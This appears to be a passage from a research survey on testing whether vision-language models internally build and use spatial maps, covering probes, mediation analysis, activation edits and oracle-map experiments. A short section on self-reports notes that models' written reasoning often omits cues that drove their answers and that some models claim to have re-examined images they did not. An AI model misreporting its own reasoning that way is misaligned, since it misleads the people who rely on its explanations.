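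On statements where the picture was misleading, Dan found that a probe at the last token before the answer recovered the truth 65.8% of the time, while the model itself was right 51.0% of the time. But a program that Dan trained only on measurements of the picture, such as the objects' sizes and positions in pixels, scored 65.2%. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had computed the truth without reporting it. The same accuracy would be expected if facts about the picture had reached that token and the probe had worked out the truth from them.

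A related worry is that the probe may learn the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, when researchers were using probes to look for grammar in language models. They gave the probe a second, meaningless task, called a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. They defined

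selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For coordinates, a control task could assign each object, such as the red cube or the blue sphere, a random position that stays the same across all scenes. Suppose a probe gets 90% of the real positions right. If it gets 30% on the control task, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is 60 points, and the real result is fairly convincing. If it gets 85%, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the probe can learn arbitrary positions almost as well as real ones. High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the information.

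More recent spatial studies use several checks. The most basic are keeping the probe linear and testing it on new scenes. Dan compared the probe with a reader of the input. Unlike a control task, this measures what the hidden states add beyond the input. Wang and Gao compared their layouts with 1,000 random shufflings of the objects. The strongest check is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

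*Grid2Matrix* includes a similar check. Its probe has a hidden layer, so it isn't strictly linear and could compute part of the answer itself. But when the researchers trained the same probe on the version of Qwen's encoder from before multimodal training, accuracy on 32 by 32 grids was 75.4% instead of 100%. Since the probe was the same, the difference must come from the encoder.

There may also be no map for a probe to find. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 text models short passages about family trees, ages and similar relations. A passage might state that Alice is Beth's mother and Beth is Carol's mother, and the model had to work out how Alice and Carol were related. The researchers transplanted parts of the activations from one passage to another and found that the models mostly stored the separate links and combined them only when a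 question required it, rather than placing everyone in a single coordinate system.

These passages described only three people or things at a time, so the result may not carry over to rooms full of furniture. But if a model stores "the lamp is right of the sofa" and "the chair is behind the lamp" as separate links, a trained probe might assemble them into coordinates that the model never computed. A prompted probe has the same problem, because a model asked for a JSON map may build one on the spot. Errors in building that map would be weak evidence of how the model answers a question that needs only one link.

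### Closed models and self-reports

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release their models' activations, so outside researchers studying the strongest models can only work with their outputs. This is the main reason prompted probes persist. The map in *Theory of Space* works with any model that can write JSON. Answer probabilities are an intermediate option when the provider releases them, and *AnswerMap* demonstrated its method on GPT-6 Sol through the model's public interface.

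Probing an open model in place of a closed one doesn't solve the problem, because the two may work differently. When Dan gave the two Qwen models the exact coordinates of the objects as text, they answered only 53% and 56% of the true-or-false questions correctly. The three closed models got 92 to 96% with the same input. A layout found inside a model that can barely use coordinates is weak evidence about how a much stronger model uses its own layout.

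So for closed models, much depends on how accurately they report their own states. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026), a study of how models communicate through drawings, summarizes recent work on this. Models' written reasoning often omits cues that affected their answers, and multimodal models' reasoning includes image cues even less often than text cues. Some models describe images they were not given, or write that they looked at an image again when they did not. Models' reports of tendencies acquired in training are only partly accurate.

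Most of this evidence concerns explanations and tendencies, which are harder to report than the position of a lamp. A researcher who requests a map is asking the model to describe the room, not to examine itself, and then treats the reply as a report of what the model believes. A model with poor self-knowledge could therefore still produce a map that matches its belief. An accurate map doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, since the researcher has compared it only with the room.

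*AnswerMap* tests this more directly by comparing two measurements of the same model's belief, without using the correct answer. The researchers prompted Qwen3-VL-4B to point at an object, then checked whether the point fell in a high-probability area of the map built from the model's answer probabilities. The cell containing the point ranked above a random cell 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they built the map from a different image, agreement fell to chance. This is decent evidence that a model's stated location usually agrees with its probabilities, at least when the object is in view. However, both measurements come from the model's output, so they could agree and still miss something in the activations.

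## The case for requiring interventions

A written map and an answer can agree merely because both come from the same belief. Some researchers therefore count a representation as part of a model's reasoning only if changing it changes the answer as predicted. Neither an accurate map nor a layout that a probe can read from the activations meets this standard on its own. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a study of text-only models that draw by writing code, warns that "decodability is presence, not use".

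The words "as predicted" matter because almost any damage to a model's input or activations can change its answers. If a researcher moves the chair on the map and the model starts answering at random, the result shows that the model is fragile but reveals little about how it keeps track of the chair.

### Mediation

To measure how much of the observations' effect on the answer passes through the map, researchers can use the indirect effect from mediation analysis:

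indirect effect = E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]

Here *x* stands for the model's actual observations, say of a room where the chair is north-east of the lamp, and *x′* for observations of the same room with the chair to the north-west. M(x) and M(x′) are the maps the model forms from *x* and *x′*. Y(x, m) is the outcome when the model has the observations *x* and the map *m*, such as the probability that it answers "north-west". E is the average over many scenes and questions. The formula compares an ordinary run with one in which the researcher leaves the observations alone but swaps in the map from the other version of the room.

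Suppose the model gives "north-west" a probability of 5% in the ordinary run and 75% after the swap, so the indirect effect is 70 points. If it gives 95% with both the new observations and the new map, the total effect of moving the chair is 90 points, and swapping the map alone reproduces about 78% of it. If the model writes its JSON map separately from its answer, as in the common-cause picture, swapping the JSON doesn't change the answer, so the indirect effect is zero.

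M can also stand for hidden states. In that case, researchers run the model on both scenes, copy the hidden states at one layer from one run into the other, and let the model finish its answer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) calls this an interchange intervention.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, did this with photographs and their mirror images. As in the example above, they measured what fraction of the effect of mirroring the photograph the copied activations reproduced. Copying the activations of the image patches had a strong effect in early layers, while copying those of the text had more effect in later ones. Copying only the activations of the words for the objects, such as "dog", worked in a narrow band of middle layers.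 A researcher who copied the right activations at the wrong layer could therefore find no effect.

Changing the scene doesn't isolate the map, because it changes the observations too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, secretly moved furniture in the rooms rather than on the map. *AnswerMap* tests whether deleting the part of the image its map points to breaks correct answers more often than deleting a random part of the same size. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also edits images. In one example, removing a stroller changes Qwen3.5-9B's answer about what a woman is pushing from "stroller" to "none". Such tests can show that an answer depends on an object, but not that it does so through a map.

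### Changing one object on the map

A researcher could isolate the map's effect by changing a single entry. Suppose the map has the lamp at (0, 0) and the chair at (2, 2), so the chair is north-east of the lamp. The researcher moves the chair to (−2, 2) and asks for its direction and distance from the lamp. If the model answers from the map, the direction should become north-west, but the distance should stay the same because the chair is still about 2.8 units away, which the benchmark labels "mid". Moving the sofa instead should change neither part of the answer, so that edit serves as a placebo that measures how much answers change merely because the map was edited.

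Over many edits, the score is the share of answers that match the edited map. The researcher should include only questions on which the model's original answer matched the original map, since otherwise there was no agreement to test. If, after 100 edits, 80 answers match the edited map, 12 stay as they were and 8 match neither version, the model's answers usually follow the map on this kind of question. That doesn't mean 80% of the model's reasoning happens in the map. The model might follow every change in position and ignore every change in facing direction, so the researcher should also score each question type separately.

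The score also needs a comparison with chance. If an edit merely disrupts the model, so that it picks one of the seven other compass directions at random, it will still give the predicted answer about 14% of the time. If the only options are "left" and "right", every change of answer counts as a success.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this problem. A vision encoder gives each patch of an image a code for its row and column. The researchers left the pixels alone and mirrored only the column codes, so that in a grid 32 patches wide, a patch in column 3 got the code for column 28. The answer then matched the one for a flipped image on 84% to 93% of left–right questions, depending on the model. Mirroring the position numbers that the language model uses for the same patches changed at most 2.8% of the answers checked.

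But other changes to the codes had large effects too. Shifting the codes by half the grid flipped most answers, but this shift swaps the halves of the image, so it often reverses the two objects. Random shuffles are more informative. They flipped many answers even when they kept the two objects in the same order, and flipped 19 to 31 points more when they reversed it. So the answers did tend to follow the objects' positions in the code, but much of the raw score came from disruption.

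A model can use the map and still answer wrongly after an edit. If it swaps the target and reference objects, it will answer south-east instead of north-west. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) adjusts the activations that distinguish these two objects, which can make a model's answers to paired questions more consistent without retraining.

### Maps in the prompt

If the researcher edits a map in the prompt, a high score shows only that the model can follow a supplied map. When the model answers directly, its input contains no such map. Adding one gives it new information, which a capable model will probably use regardless of how it normally works. Similarly, someone who usually finds their way home by landmarks can follow a street map, and would get lost if the map were wrong.

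A low score is also hard to interpret if the observations are still in the prompt. The model may rely on the images, which show the chair in the north-east, rather than on the map. That would be sensible, but it would reveal little about what the model does when it has only the images.

The researcher could instead edit a map that the model has just written and let it continue to its answer. This is a fair test of whether the model uses its written map. La Malfa and colleagues' swap of room names was similar. But editing a written map doesn't test direct answering. For that, the researcher has to find the part of the hidden states that encodes the chair's position and change it to encode (−2, 2). With no map in the prompt, the answer should change to north-west only if the model uses the position it encoded for itself.

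Nobody appears to have published either test for the maps in Theory of Space. The closest experiment with a multimodal model is by Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* They replaced aerial and satellite images with lists of object tokens, each encoding one object's appearance, position and size. The model did not see the rest of the image. The researchers kept the vision encoder and language model fixed and trained only a small network to connect them. They then deleted, moved or added objects. For deletions, they measured

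effect = (fall in P(yes) after deleting the target) − (fall in P(yes) after deleting an irrelevant object)

where "yes" is the answer to a question such as whether there is a ship in a given region. If P(yes) falls by 30 points when they delete the only ship and by 5 when they delete a car elsewhere, the effect is 25 points.

After ordinary training on questions and answers, deletions had almost no effect in crowded images, which had a median of about 47 objects. The average effect was 0.2 or 0.3 points, depending on how the researchers outlined the objects. In images that averaged fewer than two objects, the average effect was 14.8 or 8.5 points. Adding edited examples to the training raised the 8.5-point effect to 51.0 points, but raised the effects in crowded images by only 4 to 5 points.

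The models did use the tokens. They reached 92% to 96% of the accuracy of a similar model that received image patches, and did worse when the researchers gave them another image's tokens. So a model can depend on a list of objects as a whole and still barely respond to a change in one of them. One possible reason is that each object's features also contain information about its surroundings, so the tokens around a deleted ship still suggest a ship. The results after edit training don't show how the original model worked, because edit training trained the model to respond to edits.

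### Edits to activations

The best-known activation edits were made on Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. They then altered the activations until the probes classified a disc as the opposite color, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions differed from the legal moves by an average of 0.12 moves per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This is good evidence that the model predicted moves using a board state it had computed from the moves alone.

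Kang and colleagues did something similar with 11 multimodal models. They put pictures of objects at each position in a 4 by 4 grid and recorded the activations for the object's name. They then subtracted each object's average and averaged over objects to get one vector for each position. To move an object, they added the vector for the new position and subtracted the vector for the mirror-image position. In questions about photographs, this switched the model's preference between opposite answers in a median of 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

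The same kind of edit also changed answers about whether an object was near another or between two others. A vector that only encouraged the word "left" should not have done that, so these results are better evidence of a layout than the left–right answers alone. However, the positions are in a single flat picture, not on a floor plan of several rooms.

Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, succeeded in 74.3% of their attempts to steer the direction a text model gave for an object. But they added their vectors at the last token before the answer, where a vector for "right" might make the word "right" more likely without changing the model's layout. Researchers can check for this kind of problem by making edits along the wrong axis or at a word that does not name the object. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), both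 kinds of edit had almost no effect on the answers.

Some activation-editing experiments don't measure whether the model's answer changes. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao added a vector to an object's hidden states at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used their own probe to read the object's position again. The reading moved in the intended direction in 90% of trials, compared with 48.3% for a control vector. They conclude that the model actively uses the layout, but they changed M in the mediation formula without measuring Y, the model's answer. They had also chosen the vector because the probe responds to it, so the shift in the probe's reading was expected.

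Even a successful edit may work for only one type of question. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that changing activations in the middle layers of text models moved their outputs towards the altered layout, but that the spatial features were fragile and differed between tasks. A model might therefore use one representation to work out the direction of the lamp and another to work out the route back to the door.

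### Removing information

Researchers can also try to erase a position instead of changing it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. They removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words. To control for general damage, they also measured the effect of removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much removing that property hurt BERT's performance.

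Cui, Prakash and colleagues used a visual version of this test. They showed models three colored squares in a row and asked for the color of the square next to a given one. To remove information about the squares' order, they replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-colored square shown alone in the middle of another image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

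Removing information shows whether a model needs it, but tests a weaker prediction than a swap does. A researcher who erases the chair's position can predict only that the model will do worse on questions about the chair, while one who moves the chair can predict the specific answer the model should give.

### Corrupted reasoning

For written reasoning, the standard reference is a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic. They cut a model's chain of thought off early, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from it, and checked whether its final answer changed. Compared with answering without written steps, writing them out changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Fu and colleagues' comparison of multiplication and addition, described earlier, followed the same approach.

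*Autoregressive Mosaics* tests layouts with an intervention. The researchers stopped two text-only models after the first shape in a drawing, added the model's own next line of code with the shape in that line moved, and let the model continue. They then measured how often it drew anything more. Moving the shape a median of 9 pixels, to a place the original drawing never used, changed that rate by about 40 points in both models. Moving it 4 pixels, onto a place the model would have filled later, changed the rate by 8 points in one model and 16 in the other.

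This comes close to editing a map, since the models responded to a change in a layout they had written. But whether a model keeps drawing is a crude measure, because the layout doesn't determine it in the way that a chair's new position determines the answer "north-west". The more specific analysis of where the models drew gave mixed results.

Some models "think" in hidden vectors instead of words before answering a question about an image. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that these vectors encoded little about the image or the question. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that replacing the vectors had little or no effect on the answers of four such systems. To mediate between the input and the answer, the vectors would have to be affected by the input and affect the answer, and neither link was strong.

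*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) gives a reason replacement can fail even when the vectors are informative. The original image is still available, so the model can get the answer from it instead.

### Forcing answers through concepts

One way to close the second route is to build the model without it, as Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did in 2020 with concept bottleneck models. One of their models takes an X-ray of a knee and first predicts named features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A second part of the model grades the severity of arthritis from those predictions alone. Mediation therefore holds by design, because the X-ray can affect the grade only through the predicted features. If a doctor corrects the score for bone spurs, the grade can change accordingly.

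In a bottleneck for maps, the model would write its map, then answer from the map alone after the observations are deleted. Any error in the answer would then have to come from the map or from the reasoning after it.

However, concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest. A score for "bone spurs" is usually a number such as 0.71, not a yes or no, and training can lead the model to use small differences, such as between 0.71 and 0.74, to pass on something else about the knee. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this problem, called leakage, with handwritten digits in 2021. Their concept scores covered only whether a digit was a 4 or a 5, yet a model could use them to tell odd from even among the other digits better than chance.

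A JSON map could carry hidden information in similar ways. If it allowed decimals, a model trained to answer through it could put the chair at 2.01 instead of 2.00 to record that it had seen the chair clearly. Whole numbers would prevent this, but the model could still encode information in the order it lists the objects. The answers would then depend on the map, as intended, but not only on the positions a researcher reads from it.

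A bottleneck doesn't guarantee sensible responses to edits either. Son and colleagues cite IntCEM, a later concept model that was trained on interventions because ordinary training may do too little to make a model use corrections. A model with a map bottleneck is also a different system from one that answers directly, so its errors can be easier to trace without revealing how GPT-5.2 answers when it can still see the images.

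### Where interventions can mislead

Requiring an intervention on the map may be too strict for diagnosis, because a diagnostic proxy needn't influence the answer, just as a thermometer needn't cause the fever it detects. The case for requiring an intervention on the belief is stronger. If a researcher blames a wrong answer on the model's belief about the chair, correcting that belief should correct the answer.

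Edits can also put a model into a state it would never otherwise enter. An edit that moves a chair in the activations may leave separate information that the chair is behind the sofa, so the model then represents two incompatible positions. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues scaled each added vector to five times the length of the activation it changed, although they say the edit roughly preserved the overall size of the activations. Disturbance alone can change many answers, as the 29.5% that switched with random vectors shows. The Othello-GPT results are somewhat reassuring, because half of the test boards could not arise in legal play, and on those the model's predictions after an edit were off by an average of only 0.06 moves.

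Backup pathways can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real cause. In Cui, Prakash and colleagues' images of three squares, probes could read a square's position almost perfectly from the tokens that covered it. Yet swapping those tokens between the left and right squares did not reliably change the model's answer. The answer did change when the strips of background around the squares were also swapped, because the background tokens carried the same information.

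After the researchers removed the order of the squares from the encoder's output, swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers of the language model did change the answer. The language model had partly rebuilt the missing order in those layers. A researcher who tested only the intact model could have concluded that these tokens played no part. Cui, Yang and colleagues allow for this in their own study. When editing one route leaves the answer unchanged, they say only that they detect no use of that route while the other routes are intact.

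For closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, outside researchers can edit only the prompt. Removing the observations from the prompt would keep the model from relying on them instead of the edited map, but its answers would then follow the edits even if it normally works in some other way. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests models' accounts of themselves by asking a model what it would answer with different inputs, then supplying those inputs and checking whether the answers match. This works with closed models, but the study makes no claim about internal computation. It cites an argument by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are faithful.

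## What a high score with the true map shows

When Zhang and colleagues put the true map in the prompt, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 95%. This near-ceiling score is evidence that, at least for the questions asked, the map format contains the information needed and the models can read it and do the geometry. We can't infer anything from it about how the models normally reason, including whether they use a map like this one.

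### Format, reading and normal use

A map format is sufficient for a question if any two scenes with the same map also have the same answer. For scenes *s* and *s′*, with *m* for the map and *a* for the right answer,

m(s) = m(s′) implies a(s) = a(s′)

A map format that omits headings fails this condition for perspective-taking questions, because two scenes that differ only in which way the sofa faces would have the same map but different answers.

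This property doesn't depend on any model, so a researcher can check it with a program that calculates every answer from the true map. A model's score measures format and reading together. Ignoring lucky guesses, it is roughly

score ≈ F × R

where F is the share of questions for which the format is sufficient, and R is the share of those that the model works out correctly. Neither can exceed 1, so a score of 0.95 means that both are at least 0.95. A score of 0.40 is much harder to interpret. The format could be perfect and the model poor at reading it, or the other way round, or both could be mediocre.

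The formula leaves out whether the model normally uses a map, because a capable model will probably use one given in its prompt either way. A model that usually goes back to the images for every question could score 95% just as easily as one that keeps track of coordinates.

In terms of probability, the result should change a researcher's odds that the model normally uses a map by the ratio

P(95% | normally uses a map) / P(95% | does not)

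If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A model that normally uses maps might be slightly better at reading them, which would push the ratio a little above 1.

### Where the true map had room to help

Allocentric mapping questions ask for the objects' coordinates, so the model only has to copy them from the true map or, at most, convert them to a different origin. This doesn't inflate the average much. If the models scored 100% on allocentric mapping and 95% overall, they averaged 94.4% on the other eight question types.

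A bigger problem is that a 95% average over nine types could hide a failure on one. If eight types were at 100%, the ninth could be as low as 55%. Since half the marks on perspective taking are for distance, the average alone doesn't prove that the models used the headings on the map. Scores for each type would settle this.

The true map also had much more room to improve scores with images than with text. GPT-5.2 already scored 90.4% from the scripted text logs, so it could do most of the geometry from a written description. With images, the true map raised the score by 38 points over the scripted logs (57.1%) and by 49 over the model's own exploration (46.0%). Roughly 11 of those 49 points reflect the difference between the model's exploration and the script's, which the true map also makes up for because it includes objects that the model never went to look at.

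The test might have revealed more about the weaker models, for which Zhang and colleagues report no result. Qwen3-VL scored 45.6%, InternVL-3.5 37.4% and GLM-4.6V 23.4% when working from the text logs, which don't require recognizing anything in an image. These models could have failed to combine the observations into a layout, or failed at the geometry afterwards. With the true map in the prompt, they would only have to do the geometry.

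The result also covers only maps of one size. In scenes with four rooms instead of three, GPT-5.2's accuracy from the scripted image logs fell to 52.6%. Some of that drop might remain even with a true map, if longer maps are harder to read.

### A small model with the true map

Some of the same researchers had already given a model the true map and got the opposite result. In *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, the first version of the MindCube paper, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 1,050 multiple-choice questions about sets of photographs. The camera turns on the spot in the "rotation" questions and circles a group of objects in the "around" questions. In the "among" questions, each photograph shows a central object in front of one of its neighbors, and the model has to combine the photographs to work out where the objects are.

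The true map gave the position of every object and camera, and the direction each camera faced. The researchers compared this map with other kinds of help, without training the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | All | Rotation | Among | Around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 37.81 | 34.00 | 36.00 | 45.20 |
| One extra in-between view, direct answer | 37.90 | 35.50 | 37.33 | 41.20 |
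| Two extra in-between views, direct answer | 37.81 | 35.50 | 36.50 | 42.80 |
| True map, direct answer | 32.00 | 35.00 | 30.50 | 33.20 |
| Written reasoning, then answer | 40.48 | 32.00 | 36.00 | 58.00 |
| Own map with cameras, reasoning, then answer | 40.57 | 21.00 | 43.00 | 50.40 |
| Own map of objects only, reasoning, then answer | 41.33 | 25.00 | 39.67 | 58.40 |
| True map, reasoning, then answer | 41.43 | 37.00 | 41.67 | 44.40 |

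(The researchers also planned to have the model write a map and answer without reasoning, but dropped this because it mixed reasoning into the map even when told not to.)

Accuracy fell by 5.81 points when the model had the true map and answered directly. Two runs of this size might differ by about 4 points by chance, so the drop is larger than chance would likely explain. Random guessing would score about 33% on this mix of questions, so the model did no better with the true map than it would have by guessing.

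Yin and colleagues conclude that a map alone is not enough and that the model has to reason over it. They stress the rise in accuracy from 37.81% when the model answers directly from the photographs to 41.43% when it has the true map and reasons. But reasoning without any map already reached 40.48%. The true map added 0.95 points, or 10 questions out of 1,050, which could easily be chance.

The small overall gain is also the net result of large changes in opposite directions. Compared with reasoning alone, reasoning with the true map produced 34 more correct answers in the "among" group and 10 more in the "rotation" group, but 34 fewer in the "around" group. The map may have helped when the model had to piece the scene together and interfered when the photographs were enough.

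The model also did about as well after writing its own map (41.33%) as it did with the true one (41.43%). Yet when the researchers scored maps written by the same model, at most 7.43% had every relation between the objects right. If the model had been taking its answers from the map, the true map should have helped far more than its own. It more likely made little use of either.

The later version of the paper, *MindCube*, reports the same accuracies as the first but describes the true-map conditions differently. In the first version, the model receives the map, the photographs and the question. The later version lists only the map and the question as input. The same scores can't come from two different experiments, so one description must be wrong or incomplete.

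What the drop means depends on whether the photographs stayed in the prompt. If they did, adding a correct map made the model worse, perhaps by distracting it. If they were removed, the model had only the map to go on and guessed, which would be a cleaner test of the map's format and the model's ability to read it, and a clearer failure.

### True maps added to video

Mou, He and colleagues (2026), in *ViSRA*, found something similar with video. They used 779 questions from VSI-Bench, a benchmark of walk-through videos of real rooms, and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the true map of each room along with the video. Accuracy fell on six types of question, including the relative direction of several objects, which you would expect a map to make easy. In one example, a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered a question correctly from the video but wrongly once it had a map.

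Mou and colleagues conclude that current models can miss spatial relations that are obvious to people. The evidence is only suggestive, because they show the results for each question type only in a chart and don't test whether the drops could be due to chance. VSI-Bench has eight question types. If the subset covered all eight and the map made no difference, scores would fall on six or more types about one time in seven.

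A map of positions also doesn't help with some benchmark questions, such as those about the size of a table or the order in which objects first appear on screen. A drop on those questions might mean only that the model paid attention to irrelevant information. The drop on relative direction is more informative, since those questions require only positions.

### Poor format or poor reader

When a model does badly with the true map, the map may lack something, or the model may be unable to use it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by giving the map to a different reader. Mou and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this, although it uses estimated positions rather than true ones. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B tools that detect objects in the video, estimate where each one is in the room and calculate the direction from one to another. On the full benchmark, its accuracy on relative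 direction rose from 39.6% to 71.7%.

So even imperfect positions are enough to answer most of these questions when a program does the geometry. The true map is therefore unlikely to have failed for lack of information, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B probably used it poorly. The comparison isn't exact, because the tools also changed how the model approached each question.

A map can also contain the right information in a format that a particular model handles badly. *When More Is Less* (Akasaka and Han, 2026) gave three small models extra facts about a picture, such as how far away an object was or which way it faced, and supplied some of them both as numbers and in words. Raw angles and depths made most of the models worse, by up to 9.2 points, while the same facts in words generally helped. A JSON map consists mostly of numbers, so a small model might do better with "the lamp is north-east of the chair"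 than with two pairs of coordinates.

Akasaka and Han also found that one extra fact worked best, and that accuracy tended to fall as they added more, up to nine. They attribute this to overload. But they added the facts in order of how useful each had been alone, so the later ones were always weaker. The facts also came from other vision models and contained errors. A coarse phrase like "facing left" can still be right when the estimated angle is 30 degrees off, which may partly explain why words did better.

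The studies may disagree because strong models can read a true map and small ones often can't. The best evidence for this is Dan's test, in which the three large closed models used exact coordinates far better than the two small Qwen models did, although all five received the same input.

Part of the disagreement may be because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are reasoning models, which reason before they answer. But reasoning can't explain all of it, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached only 41.43% when it reasoned over the true map.

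The benchmarks also differ, since MindCube uses photographs and rougher maps instead of tidy computer-generated rooms. The obvious experiment is to give MindCube's true maps to a strong model, but *MindCube* reports true-map results only for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5 scored 47.59% on the full benchmark without them, which leaves plenty of room for a good map to help.

*Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence that model size matters. The researchers rebuilt parts of a university campus as a 3D simulation from real footage. A model sees what is ahead and to either side, and has to walk to the place shown in a goal photograph and stop there. In 255 hard cases, the researchers added an overhead picture of the area with the route drawn on it. Qwen3-VL-8B's successes fell from 12 to 5, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 10 to 21 and Qwen3-VL-32B's from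 15 to 20. These numbers are small, and Qwen3.5-9B, also a small model, improved from 1 to 3, but the two larger models benefited from the map, which seems to have confused Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Partial oracles

Even when a true map raises accuracy, it corrects every kind of map error at once. GPT-5.2's gain of 38 points with images could come from correcting positions, correcting headings or adding objects missing from its own map. A partial oracle makes only one of these corrections, so the change in accuracy can be traced to it.

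To test headings in Theory of Space, a researcher could correct the headings in a model's written map and leave its positions unchanged. A second condition would correct only the positions. The baseline should include the model's uncorrected map in the prompt, because having any map there may change the model's answers.

Suppose the results for perspective taking were as follows.

| | Model's own headings | True headings |
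|---|---|---|
| Model's own positions | 36 | 45 |
| True positions | 60 | 95 |

Correcting the headings alone adds 9 points and correcting the positions alone adds 24, but correcting both adds 59, which is 26 more than the separate gains combined. The extra gain arises because the direction of the lamp from the sofa depends on both objects' positions and the sofa's heading. A researcher who tried only the true headings would conclude that heading hardly matters. These figures are invented, but they show why it's best to run all four combinations.

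Another design adds a known amount of error to the true map. Small errors often leave the answer unchanged. If a chair is two units east and two units north of a lamp, moving it one unit further east keeps the answer "north-east" and "mid". Moving it two units east instead makes the distance about 4.5, which is "slightly far", so the answer loses half the marks. A researcher could increase the error step by step to measure how accurate a map has to be for a given score.

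The researcher could then match the error to that of the model's own maps. Theory of Space's formula for positional accuracy makes this possible. If a map leaves nothing out,

RMSE = −L · ln(positional accuracy)

so GPT-5.2's 42.0% with images corresponds to an error of about 0.87 L. In a scene where L is 4, that is about 3.5 grid units, which is a lot in rooms six units wide. (If the model left out some objects, the error for the rest would be smaller.)

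If GPT-5.2 scored about 57% from true maps with this much error added and no images in the prompt, bad positions alone could explain its usual accuracy. If it scored only 35%, its usual answers would have to come from something better than the maps it writes. That would support the externalization gap without relying on a drop in accuracy after the model writes a map. But the added errors should resemble the model's real ones. Misplacing a whole room leaves the directions within it correct, while random errors distort those too.

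Mou and colleagues ran a partial oracle of this kind on a single component of their tool system. For about 80 questions about the number of objects of a given type in a room, they replaced the usual detector's output with objects they had marked by hand in each frame. The score rose from 55.0% to 80.6%. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report a partial oracle.

But that gain depended on the next step, which matches sightings of the same chair across frames. With a standard method for that step, perfect detection gave only 60.7%. So a partial oracle can make a component look unimportant when a later one doesn't preserve the improvement.

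### Finding the bottleneck on campus

Zheng and colleagues used partial oracles to find out why Qwen3.5-27B got lost. They ran the same 150 walks with four versions of an overhead map, which showed nothing extra, the model's position, the goal's position, or both positions and the model's heading. The table shows in how many walks the model stopped near the goal and in how many it came near the goal at any point.

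| In the prompt | Stopped within 2.5 m | Stopped within 5 m | Ever within 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 20 | 55 | 59 |
| Map only | 21 | 61 | 80 |
| Map and own position | 22 | 61 | 76 |
| Map and goal position | 22 | 51 | 65 |
| Map, both positions and heading | 37 | 70 | 90 |

The last condition alone shows only that the model lacked something the full map provides. The other conditions help identify what was missing. The map alone brought the model near the goal in 21 more walks, but the model stopped there in only 6 more. Neither the model's position nor the goal's helped much without the other, which makes sense because planning a route requires both. The map alone probably didn't help more because the model has trouble finding these positions on it. In a separate test with four options, it correctly picked out its own position or the goal's on an overhead map only 43.2% of the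 time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that localization errors contribute a lot to the failures. The gain from 20 to 37 at the stricter distance is probably real, while the gain from 55 to 70 is less certain with so few walks. They list heading as an addition only in the full condition, so the jump could come from having both positions or from knowing which way the model faces. A condition with both positions but no heading would separate these two explanations. It would also be the closest equivalent to a test of facing in Theory of Space.

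Most walks failed even when the model had the full information. A program that calculated its moves from the true position of the goal succeeded every time. The program may have had more information about obstacles than the overhead picture shows, but much of the remaining failure probably comes from the model's difficulty turning a map into moves. The all-or-nothing test in Theory of Space didn't have this complication, because its two models were nearly perfect once they had the map.

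In a second set of tests, the same model proposed several moves at each step, and the simulator rendered what the model would see after each one. When the model chose among these previews, it stopped within 5 meters of the goal in 62 walks instead of 55. When a program chose the move that ended closest to the goal, the number rose to 113.

Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that poor foresight contributes to the failures. But the program had access to the distance to the goal, which previews don't show, so the jump to 113 measures the value of knowing which move is best. It suggests that the model often proposed good moves but failed to recognize them, even when previews showed where they led.

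## What a drop after writing the map first shows

Explicit generation gives the model no new information, yet it slightly lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to an externalization gap, but it is weak evidence for one, because several other things can lower accuracy after a model writes something down. Accuracy can fall even when what the model writes is more accurate than its direct answers.

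### Four explanations and their controls

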